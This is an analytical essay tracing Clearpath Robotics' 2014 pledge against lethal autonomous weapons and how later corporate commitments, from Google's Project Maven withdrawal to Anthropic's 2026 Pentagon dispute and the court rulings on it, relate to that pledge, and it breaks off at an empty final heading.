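# The influence of Clearpath Robotics' 2014 pledge on corporate commitments about AI weapons

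## What Clearpath promised in 2014 and how it has acted since

Clearpath Robotics is a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, based in Kitchener, Ontario. On 13 August 2014 it pledged not to build autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the final decision, and called for an international ban on them. Campaigners believed it was the first company to do so. The pledge was voluntary, and no outside body enforces it. Other technology companies have since made promises about AI weapons, and some have withdrawn theirs. It is easier to establish that Clearpath went first than that any of them acted because of it.

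Four mechatronics graduates, Ryan Gariepy, Patrick Martinson, Matt Rendall and Bryan Webb, started Clearpath in 2009, according to the University of Waterloo's *Robotics company co-founder cites Waterloo connection* (2026). The company got its name from its first project, a robot to clear minefields. According to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own notice, *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), by August 2014 Clearpath had 56 employees, and its clients included Canada's Department of National Defence, the US Department of Defense, the Canadian Space Agency, Google and MIT. A typical product was the Husky A200, an all-terrain robot.

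The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in April 2013 and seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. Academics had backed the cause from the start, but the for-profit robotics sector had not, as Robohub's *Clearpath's public stance on Killer Robots sets precedence in corporate responsibility* (2014) pointed out. Gariepy, Clearpath's chief technical officer, told Robohub that the company had followed the issue since April 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on it. Just before Christmas 2013, the staff spent a Friday afternoon debating autonomous weapons. After an internal poll, Gariepy drafted an open letter.

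### The open letter

Gariepy began by limiting the term "killer robot" to what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which he defined as systems in which "a human does not make the final decision" before the machine does something that may kill. The term did not cover every machine built for an army, or every machine that acts without human direction. A robot may drive itself, map a building and track a person and still fall outside the definition, provided that a human has to approve each potentially lethal action. Engineers and diplomats call that arrangement a human in the loop.

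Gariepy conceded that a computer was "possibly" less likely than a frightened soldier to make a rash decision under fire, but he raised several objections. A robot would lack the moral sense to resist an inhumane order. Computers could not, in the foreseeable future, judge whether a target is legitimate or whether force is proportionate. People who owned such weapons might come to value human life less, and the weapons themselves could spread fast and kill indiscriminately. The objection about judging targets would weaken as machines improved. The one about the value of life would apply even to a flawless machine, but Gariepy offered it as the company's belief and gave no evidence for it. He also tried to address a worry within his own industry that a ban would hold back civilian robotics, arguing that self-driving cars and robot caregivers do not depend on anyone first developing killer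 robots.

He demanded a ban "on an international scale", although elsewhere in the letter he asked for "the strictest regulation", which is weaker. He appealed to anyone with influence over public policy to stop the development of these weapons, and to people who saw a business in them to use their skills elsewhere. He also wrote that Clearpath would keep supplying armed forces with autonomous systems, "especially" for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue, a wording that doesn't rule out other military work.

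Clearpath promised not to build autonomous weapons in the August announcement that accompanied its letter, not in the letter itself. Stop Killer Robots quoted the announcement as saying that Clearpath had "vouched to not manufacture weaponized robots that remove humans from the loop". Gariepy made a broader promise at a UN event in New York in October. According to Clearpath Robotics (2014), he told delegates that the company would not develop such systems at all, and would also turn down opportunities from others that "might encourage their developments". The difference is considerable for a firm that sells vehicles and software for other people to build on, because the October promise also covers what Clearpath helps others to make.

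### Where the line falls

Clearpath's 2014 letter rules out a sentry robot that detects a person and opens fire unaided, but it allows a Husky that carries supplies or a camera for an army patrol, even if the Husky finds its own way. It also allows an armed vehicle whose operator approves every shot, because the letter's definition of a killer robot excludes machines with a human in the loop. Gariepy's spoken summary to Robohub went further than the letter ("When it comes to lethal weapons systems, not only do we not build them"). Clearpath narrowed this gap only in October 2022, when it and five other firms, including Boston Dynamics, promised in a letter quoted by Fortune (2022) not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

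Speed raises another difficulty. HuffPost's *Ethical Robot Companies*, a favourable 2014 comment on the pledge, brought up anti-missile systems, which may have to react before a person could consider and approve the shot. Gariepy's definition does not settle whether such a system is autonomous or merely fast, and lawyers can argue over the question.

During UN talks in Geneva, a writer for The New Atlantis (2015) asked Gariepy whether he would help a client who had an autonomous tank and wanted help only with navigation, so that it ran nobody over. Gariepy refused outright, since the client would have just admitted that the tank was a lethal autonomous weapon. The writer then asked about a drone with a taser patrolling an estate, and about a missile that uses a Clearpath algorithm to steer away from people. "I don't want to think about all that," Gariepy replied. "I have a business to run."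 He explained that a private entrepreneur can change his mind or decide as cases arise, and that he wanted a law so that he would not have to. Outside the clear cases, then, management decides what the voluntary pledge covers as each case comes up.

The letter also does not cover customers who arm a Clearpath robot themselves, which has happened. In a talk in Waterloo around late 2018, reported by the local technology hub Communitech, Gariepy said he had been shown pictures of his company's robots fitted with automatic weapons. Clearpath had sold the robot in question to a university, which he believed had lent it to a private company. "We had no control over this," he said. Clearpath Robotics' *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) let the company screen buyers before delivery. It can refuse customers, ask for full details of the end use, and cancel a sale if the buyer fails to provide a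 satisfactory end-use statement. But the terms contain no express ban on mounting weapons that Clearpath could enforce against a buyer who added a gun later.

### How campaigners used the pledge

Campaigners took up the letter within a day, mainly as an example for other firms. Stop Killer Robots urged other companies to follow Clearpath's lead, as Gariepy had said on CBC Radio he hoped they would. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the Campaign, said Clearpath had "set the ethical standard for robotics companies around the world" and looked forward to similar statements in Canada and abroad. Its director, Paul Hannon, said the pledge showed that a firm could do research on military robots without making killer robots.

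In 2013, nearly 300 roboticists and computer professionals joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics, in calling for a ban. Writing for ICRAC in *Canada's leading robot company rejects 'killer robots'* (2014), the roboticist Noel Sharkey welcomed Clearpath as the first entire company to join them and hoped the Canadian government would now have more reason to act. Robohub called Clearpath's letter a precedent for corporate responsibility in robotics.

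A writer for Vice thought the significance of the pledge was "potentially not much", because Clearpath was not a major arms company, and that change was unlikely until firms such as Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin or General Atomics signed up.

On 21 October 2014, Gariepy spoke at the Campaign's side event during the UN General Assembly, alongside the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams and a representative of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. Diplomats from about two dozen states attended, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Support at the United Nations in New York* (2014). "We're the first company to do so," he told them, and predicted that "we won't be the last".

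After those first months, campaigners rarely cited the 2014 letter. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) lists Clearpath among the corporate signers of that year's joint pledge but does not mention that it had gone first. The summary of PAX's *Don't be evil?* (2020), a survey that ranked 50 technology companies by risk, gives Google as its example of a firm taking positive steps. In November 2022, Human Rights Watch cited that October's letter to show industry support for regulation. Its release, which appeared as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity*, credited the letter to "Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies", one of which was Clearpath. No official UN document appears to name the company. Journalists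 have remembered the 2014 pledge better than campaigners have, particularly in Canada.

### What the promise cost

One objection to the pledge is that Clearpath did not sell the product it gave up. As Robohub observed, Samsung made sentry robots and iRobot made battlefield robots, and a similar promise from either might have put existing business at risk. Gariepy had already addressed this in the letter, writing that a company with military customers had "more to lose than others might" by asking governments to close off a line of research. Hannon added that the risk was probably greater for a Canadian firm, because so much research money came from abroad, especially the United States, and a principled stand could put off partners there.

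Clearpath had the skills to enter the market. In a Fast Company interview excerpted in Robohub's *This military robotics company vows to never make a killer robot* (2014), Gariepy was asked how far off such weapons were and answered, "We can do it right now, with parts I bought off the Internet". So the company did give up a real option, though that is a smaller sacrifice than giving up existing sales.

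There is little evidence that the pledge has lost Clearpath any business. In 2015 Gariepy told Morley, in *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, that he expected "a partial loss in military contracts at some point", which suggests that none had yet occurred. No published account names a contract that Clearpath refused or lost because of the pledge. This may be because, as Gariepy said at the Waterloo talk, military buyers who wanted autonomous weapons would "self-select" and go elsewhere, knowing that Clearpath would deny them support and follow-up work. If he was right, the business Clearpath lost consists of orders that buyers never placed, which outsiders cannot count.

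The benefits are easier to see. Gariepy told Morley that job applicants had brought up the pledge with interest, which the company had not expected, and he admitted to The New Atlantis that it had helped him recruit top engineers. Because of this recruiting advantage and the free publicity, the magazine's writer doubted that Clearpath had more to lose than to gain. Clearpath grew from 56 employees in August 2014 to about 100 in the second half of 2015. It might have grown faster without the pledge, but this growth rules out serious early damage.

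### Conduct since 2014

Clearpath never promised to stop selling to armed forces, and it continued to do so. In 2015 it was working with the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force. At the Waterloo talk, Gariepy called the company a defence contractor. He said it had worked with firms including Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics and, he believed, with every branch of the American and Canadian forces. So one of the arms makers whose signature Vice had wanted was doing business with Clearpath without having made any such pledge.

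The company also kept up its advocacy for some years. It joined the Campaign, Gariepy spoke at further UN meetings, and Clearpath or its founder signed the joint letters of 2017, 2018 and 2022. There is no public record of Clearpath itself building an autonomous weapon.

Rockwell Automation, an American industrial automation company, bought Clearpath in 2023, reportedly for about 600 million US dollars. Rockwell seems to have made no public statement on the pledge. An April 2025 announcement by Clearpath Robotics (2025) still lists the military among the company's markets. In July 2026, Clearpath's Rockwell-branded website still carried its posts about the 2014 UN event and the 2017 letter, but nothing newer under the heading "killer robots". Nobody has withdrawn the pledge, but it is unknown whether Rockwell's managers consider themselves bound by it.

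Gariepy, now Rockwell's vice-president of robotics, told Scott in *Clearpath Robotics' Ryan Gariepy on killer robots and Canada's defence strategy* (2026) that he supports military robots and "even weaponized robots, to some degree", given reasonable controls and certification. This is consistent with the 2014 letter, which left room for armed robots with a human in the loop. But when Scott asked where to draw the line on lethal force, Gariepy did not repeat the earlier test of who makes the final decision. He spoke of testing and certifying the technology and of a "chain of accountability", and said that accountability must lie with a human "at some point". This standard is looser than the one he set in 2014, because a commander can be accountable for a weapon that picks its own targets. Gariepy still held that AI's errors make it risky to let it decide when to kill, and that large language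 models should not be a key component of autonomous weapons. In a June interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026), he listed defence among the sectors that robots could reshape within a decade, but the pledge did not come up.

### What would count as influence

The best evidence that Clearpath influenced a later company would be people at that company naming Clearpath as a reason for their promise, in the pledge, an internal memo or an interview. A letter or meeting in which campaigners cited Clearpath to the company as an example would be weaker evidence. It would show that managers knew of the example when they decided, but not that it swayed them.

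If Clearpath's founders helped draft a later pledge or find signers for it, that would be weaker evidence that the 2014 letter had an effect. It would show that Gariepy and his colleagues had influence, but they might have done the same work without making their own promise.

Similar wording is the weakest evidence that Clearpath's pledge influenced another company's. The Campaign was making the same demand of everyone, the term LAWS was already in use at the UN, and ICRAC's petition was older than Clearpath's letter. Two companies could draw on those sources and publish nearly the same sentence without having heard of each other.

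## Joint pledges by robot makers and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, 2015–2022

In October 2014 Gariepy predicted that other companies would follow Clearpath, but the next large group to speak out was researchers. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, they published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and thousands of their colleagues signed it. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban*, the signers included Peter Norvig and Jeff Dean of Google, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In 2016 DeepMind, as a company, told a British parliamentary committee that it supported "a ban by international treaty".

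### The founders' letter of 2017

On 21 August 2017, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, released the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries. The institute is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, and the convention (CCW) is the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The signatories included Elon Musk, Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. A new group of government experts had been due to meet for the first time that day, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues.

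Gariepy was the first to sign. The organisers wrote in their press release that, until then, only Clearpath Robotics had formally called for a ban. They overlooked DeepMind's 2016 statement, but the remark shows that people working for a ban still thought of Clearpath as the pioneer.

The founders' letter is milder than Clearpath's. The founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. They warned of a "third revolution in warfare" and implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The word "ban" comes from the press release, not the letter, which Fortune (2017) described as "more circumspect". Clearpath had made a promise of its own as well as a demand on governments, but the founders promised nothing on behalf of their companies, so any of them could sign and still take military work of any kind.

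Gariepy connected the letter with Clearpath's 2014 pledge. He told the organisers that autonomous weapons "should be banned on an international scale", a phrase from his earlier letter, and in its own announcement Clearpath Robotics (2017) quoted him recalling the urgency he had written about three years before. Other signers gave different reasons, and the two leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell did not mention Clearpath. Bengio, who founded Element AI, said that such weapons hurt his sense of ethics, risked a dangerous escalation and would set back AI's good applications. Russell feared swarms of lethal microdrones. Walsh had also helped organise the researchers' letter of 2015, which was a closer model for the founders than a single company's announcement.

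### The pledge of 2018

On 18 July 2018, in Stockholm, the Future of Life Institute announced its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), whose signers promise to "neither participate in nor support" work on lethal autonomous weapons, from developing and making them to trading and using them. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries, along with 2,400 individuals. The World Economic Forum wrote of 150 companies, which is too high because the signatories include University College London, several national AI societies and campaign groups. The pledge has stayed open, and by April 2026 it had 5,218 signatures.

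The Future of Life Institute's list of organisations includes Google DeepMind but not Google, although Jeff Dean and some of Google's engineers signed as individuals. The three big arms makers whose signatures the Vice writer had wanted in 2014 are also missing.

The promise is wider than the one in Clearpath's announcement of August 2014, which concerned only what the company would manufacture. It is closer to Gariepy's promise in New York that October, which also covered helping others, and it uses the same test for what counts as an autonomous weapon. In announcing the pledge, Conn added two exclusions, for drones under human control and for systems that only defend against other weapons. The second would settle the question about anti-missile systems that Clearpath's letter left open, but it appears only in the announcement, not in the signed text. The text also does not define "support",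 so a company that sells cameras or chips to an arms maker has to decide for itself whether it is in breach.

Clearpath signed the pledge as an organisation and Gariepy signed as an individual. His press statement did not mention that Clearpath had made its own pledge first. The wording of the joint pledge seems to have come from a source other than Clearpath. In May 2018 academics had asked Google to renounce autonomous weapons in almost the same words, in ICRAC's open letter *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. Walsh, a key organiser of the pledge, signed that letter. Either text may have been drafted first, but the phrase was circulating among academics who had campaigned on the issue for years.

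### The robot makers' letter of 2022

By 2022 robot makers were more immediately worried about people fixing guns to commercial robots and posting the videos. Clearpath already knew of the problem because Gariepy had seen pictures of its own robots carrying weapons some years earlier. On 6 October 2022 Boston Dynamics responded with *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, which Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath, Open Robotics and Unitree also signed. The Robot Report pointed out that some of the armed robots had been made by companies that signed the letter.

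The six companies pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software that enables advanced robotics, and not to support others in doing so. They also pledged to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might make weaponisation harder. Clearpath's sales terms had allowed it to check end uses since at least 2020, so the pledge to review them added little new for the company.

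Gariepy's concern in 2014 was who makes the final decision to kill. The signers of the 2022 letter opposed putting weapons on general-purpose robots at all, whether a remote operator or software controlled them. A Husky with a gun and an operator who approves every shot would be acceptable under Gariepy's standard but probably not under the letter's. The letter doesn't cover an autonomous sentry gun designed as a weapon from the start, which Gariepy's standard would rule out. The signers also gave different reasons, citing "untrustworthy people" and harm to public trust in robots. They asked policymakers to prohibit misuse but did not call for a treaty.

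Stop Killer Robots responded to the pledge under the heading *Robotics industry takes a stand*, but made two criticisms, which Ventresca (2022) quoted in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*. The pledge appeared to apply only to one class of robot and its software, and it did "not rule out future cooperation or collaboration with militaries". The pledge's text supports both criticisms, and the signers added that they were "not taking issue" with existing technologies that states use to defend themselves. A year earlier, the Campaign had pointed out that Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has a subsidiary that develops tanks and unmanned weapon systems. The letter does not bind signatories' parent companies. Ghost Robotics, which makes robots that patrol the US border, did not sign.

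Clearpath did more than sign this letter. Katherine Scott, in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, wrote that Open Robotics had co-authored the text after a year of discussion with colleagues at Boston Dynamics, Clearpath and many other organisations. This is good evidence that Clearpath's people helped to shape a joint commitment, but poor evidence that the 2014 pledge influenced the other five signatories, who had the videos to worry about. The letter's closest reference to earlier promises is the phrase "those of us who have spoken on this issue in the past", which fits Boston Dynamics as well as Clearpath.

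The letter does not provide for reports or inspections, so outsiders have little way to check whether the six signatories have kept their word. In 2026 Gariepy gave qualified support to armed robots, which is compatible with the letter only if he meant purpose-built machines.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's case differs from these because the company already had the military contract when the protests began. The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google supplied object-recognition software built with TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning toolkit. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported on the contract in early 2018. Google said that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". The academics who wrote to Google in May 2018 said that it was also providing engineering expertise.

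In a letter dated 13 March, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Sergey Brin, the president of its parent company Alphabet, to explain Google's involvement in Project Maven. Mary Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, feared that software for identifying objects could easily be adapted to identify targets. She recommended that Google publicly commit not to work on fully autonomous weapons and invited it to support a treaty. In April Google sent her a statement defending the project as "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work.

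That same month Google employees petitioned Pichai to end the company's involvement. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asked for a clear policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The petition had more than 3,100 signatures when the academics wrote in support of it, and it eventually reached about 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

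The academics published their letter on 14 May with more than 800 signatures, and it had 1,179 by 25 June. They wanted Google to leave Maven, stay out of military technology altogether, keep personal data out of military operations, renounce autonomous weapons, and back a ban on them. They argued that commanders would be tempted to reduce or drop human review once they found Maven's software reliable, and pointed out that the Defense Department already planned to install image analysis on drones, including armed ones.

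On 1 June a Google executive reportedly told staff that the company would not seek to extend its work on Maven but would complete its contract, which ran into 2019. On 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles in which Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury. Google also ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm, but said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other ways.

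This limit, which Google removed in 2025, ruled out AI for weapons of any kind, including those with a human in the loop, which Clearpath had left open. Google's commitment was narrower than Clearpath's in that it did not join the call for a treaty, although the Campaign and the academics had both asked it to. How far the limit reached also depended on the words "principal purpose". Google had always maintained that the purpose of its Maven software was to flag images for people to look at, and on that reading the principles would not have excluded the contract that prompted them. Castelino judged Google "ambiguous about where it would draw the line".

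### Whether Clearpath's example reached Google

Wareham's letter does not mention Clearpath. To persuade Google, she cited its own people: Pichai's remark in January that countries should "demilitarize AI", doubts from Alphabet's former chairman Eric Schmidt, DeepMind's 2016 submission and the DeepMind signatures on the researchers' 2015 letter. The academics did not name Clearpath either, but they urged Google's leaders to join "other AI and robotics researchers and technology executives" in calling for a treaty, a group that includes Gariepy and the other founders who signed the 2017 letter. Castelino and the Campaign report no reference to Clearpath in the employees' petition or the AI principles.

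The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did cite Clearpath as an example to Amazon, in a May 2018 post encouraging the company to renounce autonomous weapons "as Clearpath Robotics and others have done". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had called such weapons "genuinely scary". The Campaign's coordinator also wrote to him to ask for a pledge but got no response, according to the Campaign's *Rise of the tech workers*.

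Clearpath may have influenced Google indirectly. Google's representatives were talking to the Campaign, which Clearpath had joined, and when the principles came out, Google staff forwarded them to Wareham with thanks for her input. Clearpath may have come up in those conversations. But Google could have made the same pledge as Clearpath and kept the Maven contract, since a human reviewed the images and Clearpath itself went on supplying robots for reconnaissance. Google's employees wanted their company to leave "warfare technology" altogether, which Clearpath had never promised to do.

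Pressure from staff explains the outcome far better. Google defended the project when only the Campaign had written to it, but gave way within about two months of the petition, after thousands of signatures and the resignations. Castelino described the decision as a response to internal protest, and the Campaign, despite having good reason to claim some credit, said that the employees had contributed "directly" to Google's commitment. Concern for its reputation probably influenced Google too. The academics reminded it of its motto, "Don't Be Evil", and of the recent Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and argued that its business rested on public trust. The two pressures are hard to separate because the staff protest was a large part of the bad publicity.

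Still, employees with scarce skills at both companies disliked the idea of building weapons. Clearpath polled its staff before it published its letter, and the pledge later helped it recruit. Google's managers learned their engineers' opinion from a petition. Employees' objections could have led the companies to make similar promises without either paying attention to the other.

In October 2018 Google declined to bid for a $10 billion Defense Department cloud contract, reportedly because the work might conflict with its principles. There is no record of Clearpath making a comparable sacrifice. Looking back on the year, the Campaign urged other companies to "follow Google's example".

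### PAX's survey of 2019

In August 2019 PAX published *Don't be evil?*, a survey of 50 companies in 12 countries that worked on technologies such as AI software, pattern recognition, drone swarms and ground robots. According to PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, PAX ranked the companies on whether they were developing technology relevant to autonomous weapons, worked on relevant military projects, and had committed not to contribute to such weapons. It rated seven companies "best practice", 22 "medium concern" and 21 "high concern". Google was rated "best practice", while Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were rated "high concern".

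PAX did not name Clearpath in its announcement, and Klare's independent account, *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (2019), does not mention the company either. By PAX's criteria, Clearpath would have had a fair claim to the top category, since it had made its commitment publicly in 2014 and again in 2018.

PAX's analysts used published material and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so the ratings reflect what companies were willing to say. Klare explained that the "high concern" group consisted of firms with relevant military work that had refused to answer. Such a firm would therefore get the same rating whether or not it was building an autonomous weapon. A top rating doesn't prove good conduct either, because companies were describing their own procedures. VisionLabs, a Russian firm, told PAX that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners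 built, and Google said that it had carried out more than 100 reviews of projects and deals.

A rating can also go out of date quickly. SoftBank, which then owned Boston Dynamics, earned its rating partly by stating that it had no weapons business. Three years later, Boston Dynamics belonged to Hyundai, which did have a weapons business. The proportion of seven in 50 may also not hold for the whole industry, because PAX picked only companies whose technology was relevant to autonomous weapons.

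The replies are more useful as evidence of why companies made their promises. PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* quotes four of the seven. Google cited its principles, SoftBank its corporate philosophy, and VisionLabs its contracts. Animal Dynamics, a British company, cited its charter and its relationship with Oxford University. None of the quoted passages mentions Clearpath or any of the joint letters.

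## Weapons limits dropped and defended, 2024–2026

After 2022, the argument over corporate limits moved from robot makers to the developers of large language models, which can summarise intercepted messages as well as ordinary email. Clearpath could promise not to build a certain kind of machine, but a company that sells a general-purpose model mostly has to limit what its customers do with it. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all loosened such limits, though Anthropic refused to give up its last two.

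Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed that OpenAI then rewrote the policy without announcing the change. The new text dropped "military and warfare" but still told users not to harm others, giving "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI had opened its products to armed forces while keeping a ban on weapons. As written, that ban was still stricter than Clearpath's promise, because it made no exception for weapons with a human in the loop.

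A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted a clearer policy and room for national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and a member of ICRAC, thought the new wording would let OpenAI supply the systems around a weapon, including command and control, while denying any involvement in weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the company had put legal compliance ahead of safety, since much military work is lawful. Two years later, the Pentagon refused to accept any limit other than lawfulness.

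On 4 February 2025, Google removed the weapons clause from its 2018 principles, along with one on surveillance that violates international norms, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*, writing that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also cited a "global competition" for AI leadership, which they believed democracies should win by working with companies to support national security and other goals. Google would now judge each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks".

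Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the weapons clause in the post. They explained why Google wanted to work with governments, but the 2018 principles had already allowed that, including work for armed forces. They did not explain why Google needed to be free to work on weapons. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the change a significant erosion and asked Google to justify it and set out its new safeguards. DeepMind remained a signatory of the 2018 pledge.

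### Anthropic's refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, were looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025, while both prohibitions were in force, the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

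That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the department's own AI platform, officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Such a term lets the military use a model for any legal purpose and prevents the supplier from setting further limits.

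Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from defence systems and from contractors' defence work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

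On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to security. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Late that day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

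Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. Two days earlier, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company, had written the memorandum justifying it, in which he warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On the morning of 4 March, he wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

### Anthropic's reasons and Clearpath's

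Anthropic's limit on weapons was almost the same as Clearpath's. By fully autonomous weapons, Amodei meant weapons that choose and attack their targets automatically, with humans "out of the loop entirely". Like Gariepy, he was willing to supply armed forces with nearly everything else.

Amodei's reasons differed from Gariepy's. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper oversight did not yet exist. Some of Gariepy's 2014 objections would have applied even to a flawless machine, and he had called for an international ban, which Amodei did not.

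Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. Clearpath could not have made that offer without breaking its October 2014 promise not to encourage such weapons. If Claude became reliable enough and the safeguards existed, Anthropic's stated objection would no longer apply, but most of Clearpath's objections would remain.

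Anthropic sometimes used more absolute language. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on AI abuses within democracies, and the company told the California court that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But its firmest objection in principle was to surveillance, which Amodei called incompatible with democratic values regardless of the state of the technology.

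Nobody in the dispute appears to have invoked Clearpath, so there is no sign of influence here if the test is whether a company's own people named Clearpath as a reason. Amodei mentioned neither Clearpath nor any of the joint pledges in his refusal or in his statement of 5 March. The California court traced Anthropic's position to its training and testing of Claude and to the company's founding purpose.

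### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that this covers hidden attacks, not a supplier that argues openly over contract terms. She also found that the department had ignored its own safeguards. It had never discussed less drastic measures, and the risk assessment, which the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence, came from Michael, the negotiator.

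The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority read the 2018 act as covering the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

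The judges also drew different conclusions from the fact that Anthropic cannot alter Claude or shut it down once it is running on a classified system. Lin concluded that the company was no more dangerous than any other supplier of AI models. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the next version, which Anthropic would train and the department would eventually need.

The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which protects free speech, so the statutes only partly explain their different rulings. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and quoted Hegseth's attack on the company's "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin was also ruling on Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are easier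 to see as punishment than an exclusion from military systems. She struck down both, and government lawyers had conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for his order.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that "manipulate" means something deliberately subversive because it appears in the 2018 act beside words like "sabotage". CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) of new uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

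On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the designation under the 2018 act stands.

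### Google's Pentagon agreement and the staff protests

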